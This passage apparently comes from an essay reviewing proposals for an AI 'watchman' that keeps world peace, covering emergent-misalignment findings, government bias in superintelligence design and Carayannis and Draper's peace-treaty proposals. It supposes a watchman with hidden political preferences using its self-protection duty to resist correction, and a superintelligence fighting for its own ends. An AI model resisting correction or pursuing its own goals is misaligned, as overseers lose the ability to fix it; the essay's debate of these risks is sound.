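Another commenter doubted that a politically neutral watchman was possible. Researchers have found that training a model to do one bad thing, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated ways. The commenter inferred that a model's values are linked, so a model trained to keep the peace would pick up other goals and political preferences. This inference is speculative, but the concern matters more for a watchman than for a chatbot. A chatbot's owner can retrain it if it favours one country, whereas a watchman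 with a hidden preference could use its duty of self-protection to resist correction, particularly if the country it favoured vetoed the change.

### A peace treaty without a policeman

Carayannis and Draper (2022), in *Optimising peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty*, would rather make war illegitimate before a superintelligence exists. They worry that a state could use a superintelligence to conquer the world, or that the superintelligence could fight for its own ends. Their treaty, which draws on Kant's idea of perpetual peace, would commit states to end existing wars, including civil wars, and to stop declaring new ones. They also intend it to discourage a pre-emptive attack on a new superintelligence that threatens nobody, and think it might signal peaceful intentions to a future superintelligence.

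Carayannis and Draper (2023), in *The challenge of advanced cyberwar and the place of cyberpeace*, expect governments to shape any superintelligence to fit their own political principles. A Chinese system could follow very different principles from an American or Russian one, so a rival might attack before the system was finished. This is also a reasonable objection to Neyman's plan, because the same governments would negotiate the rules for his watchman.

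Nobody could rule the world with a treaty that has no army behind it, but such a treaty would also do little to stop a determined invader. Germany, Italy and Japan signed the 1928 pact renouncing war and later invaded other countries, and Russia was bound by the United Nations Charter when it invaded Ukraine. A hostile superintelligence would have even less reason to respect a treaty it never signed. Negotiating such a treaty could still help people who want an AI to keep the peace, because governments would have to agree on what counts as an attack before they could tell the AI to prevent one.
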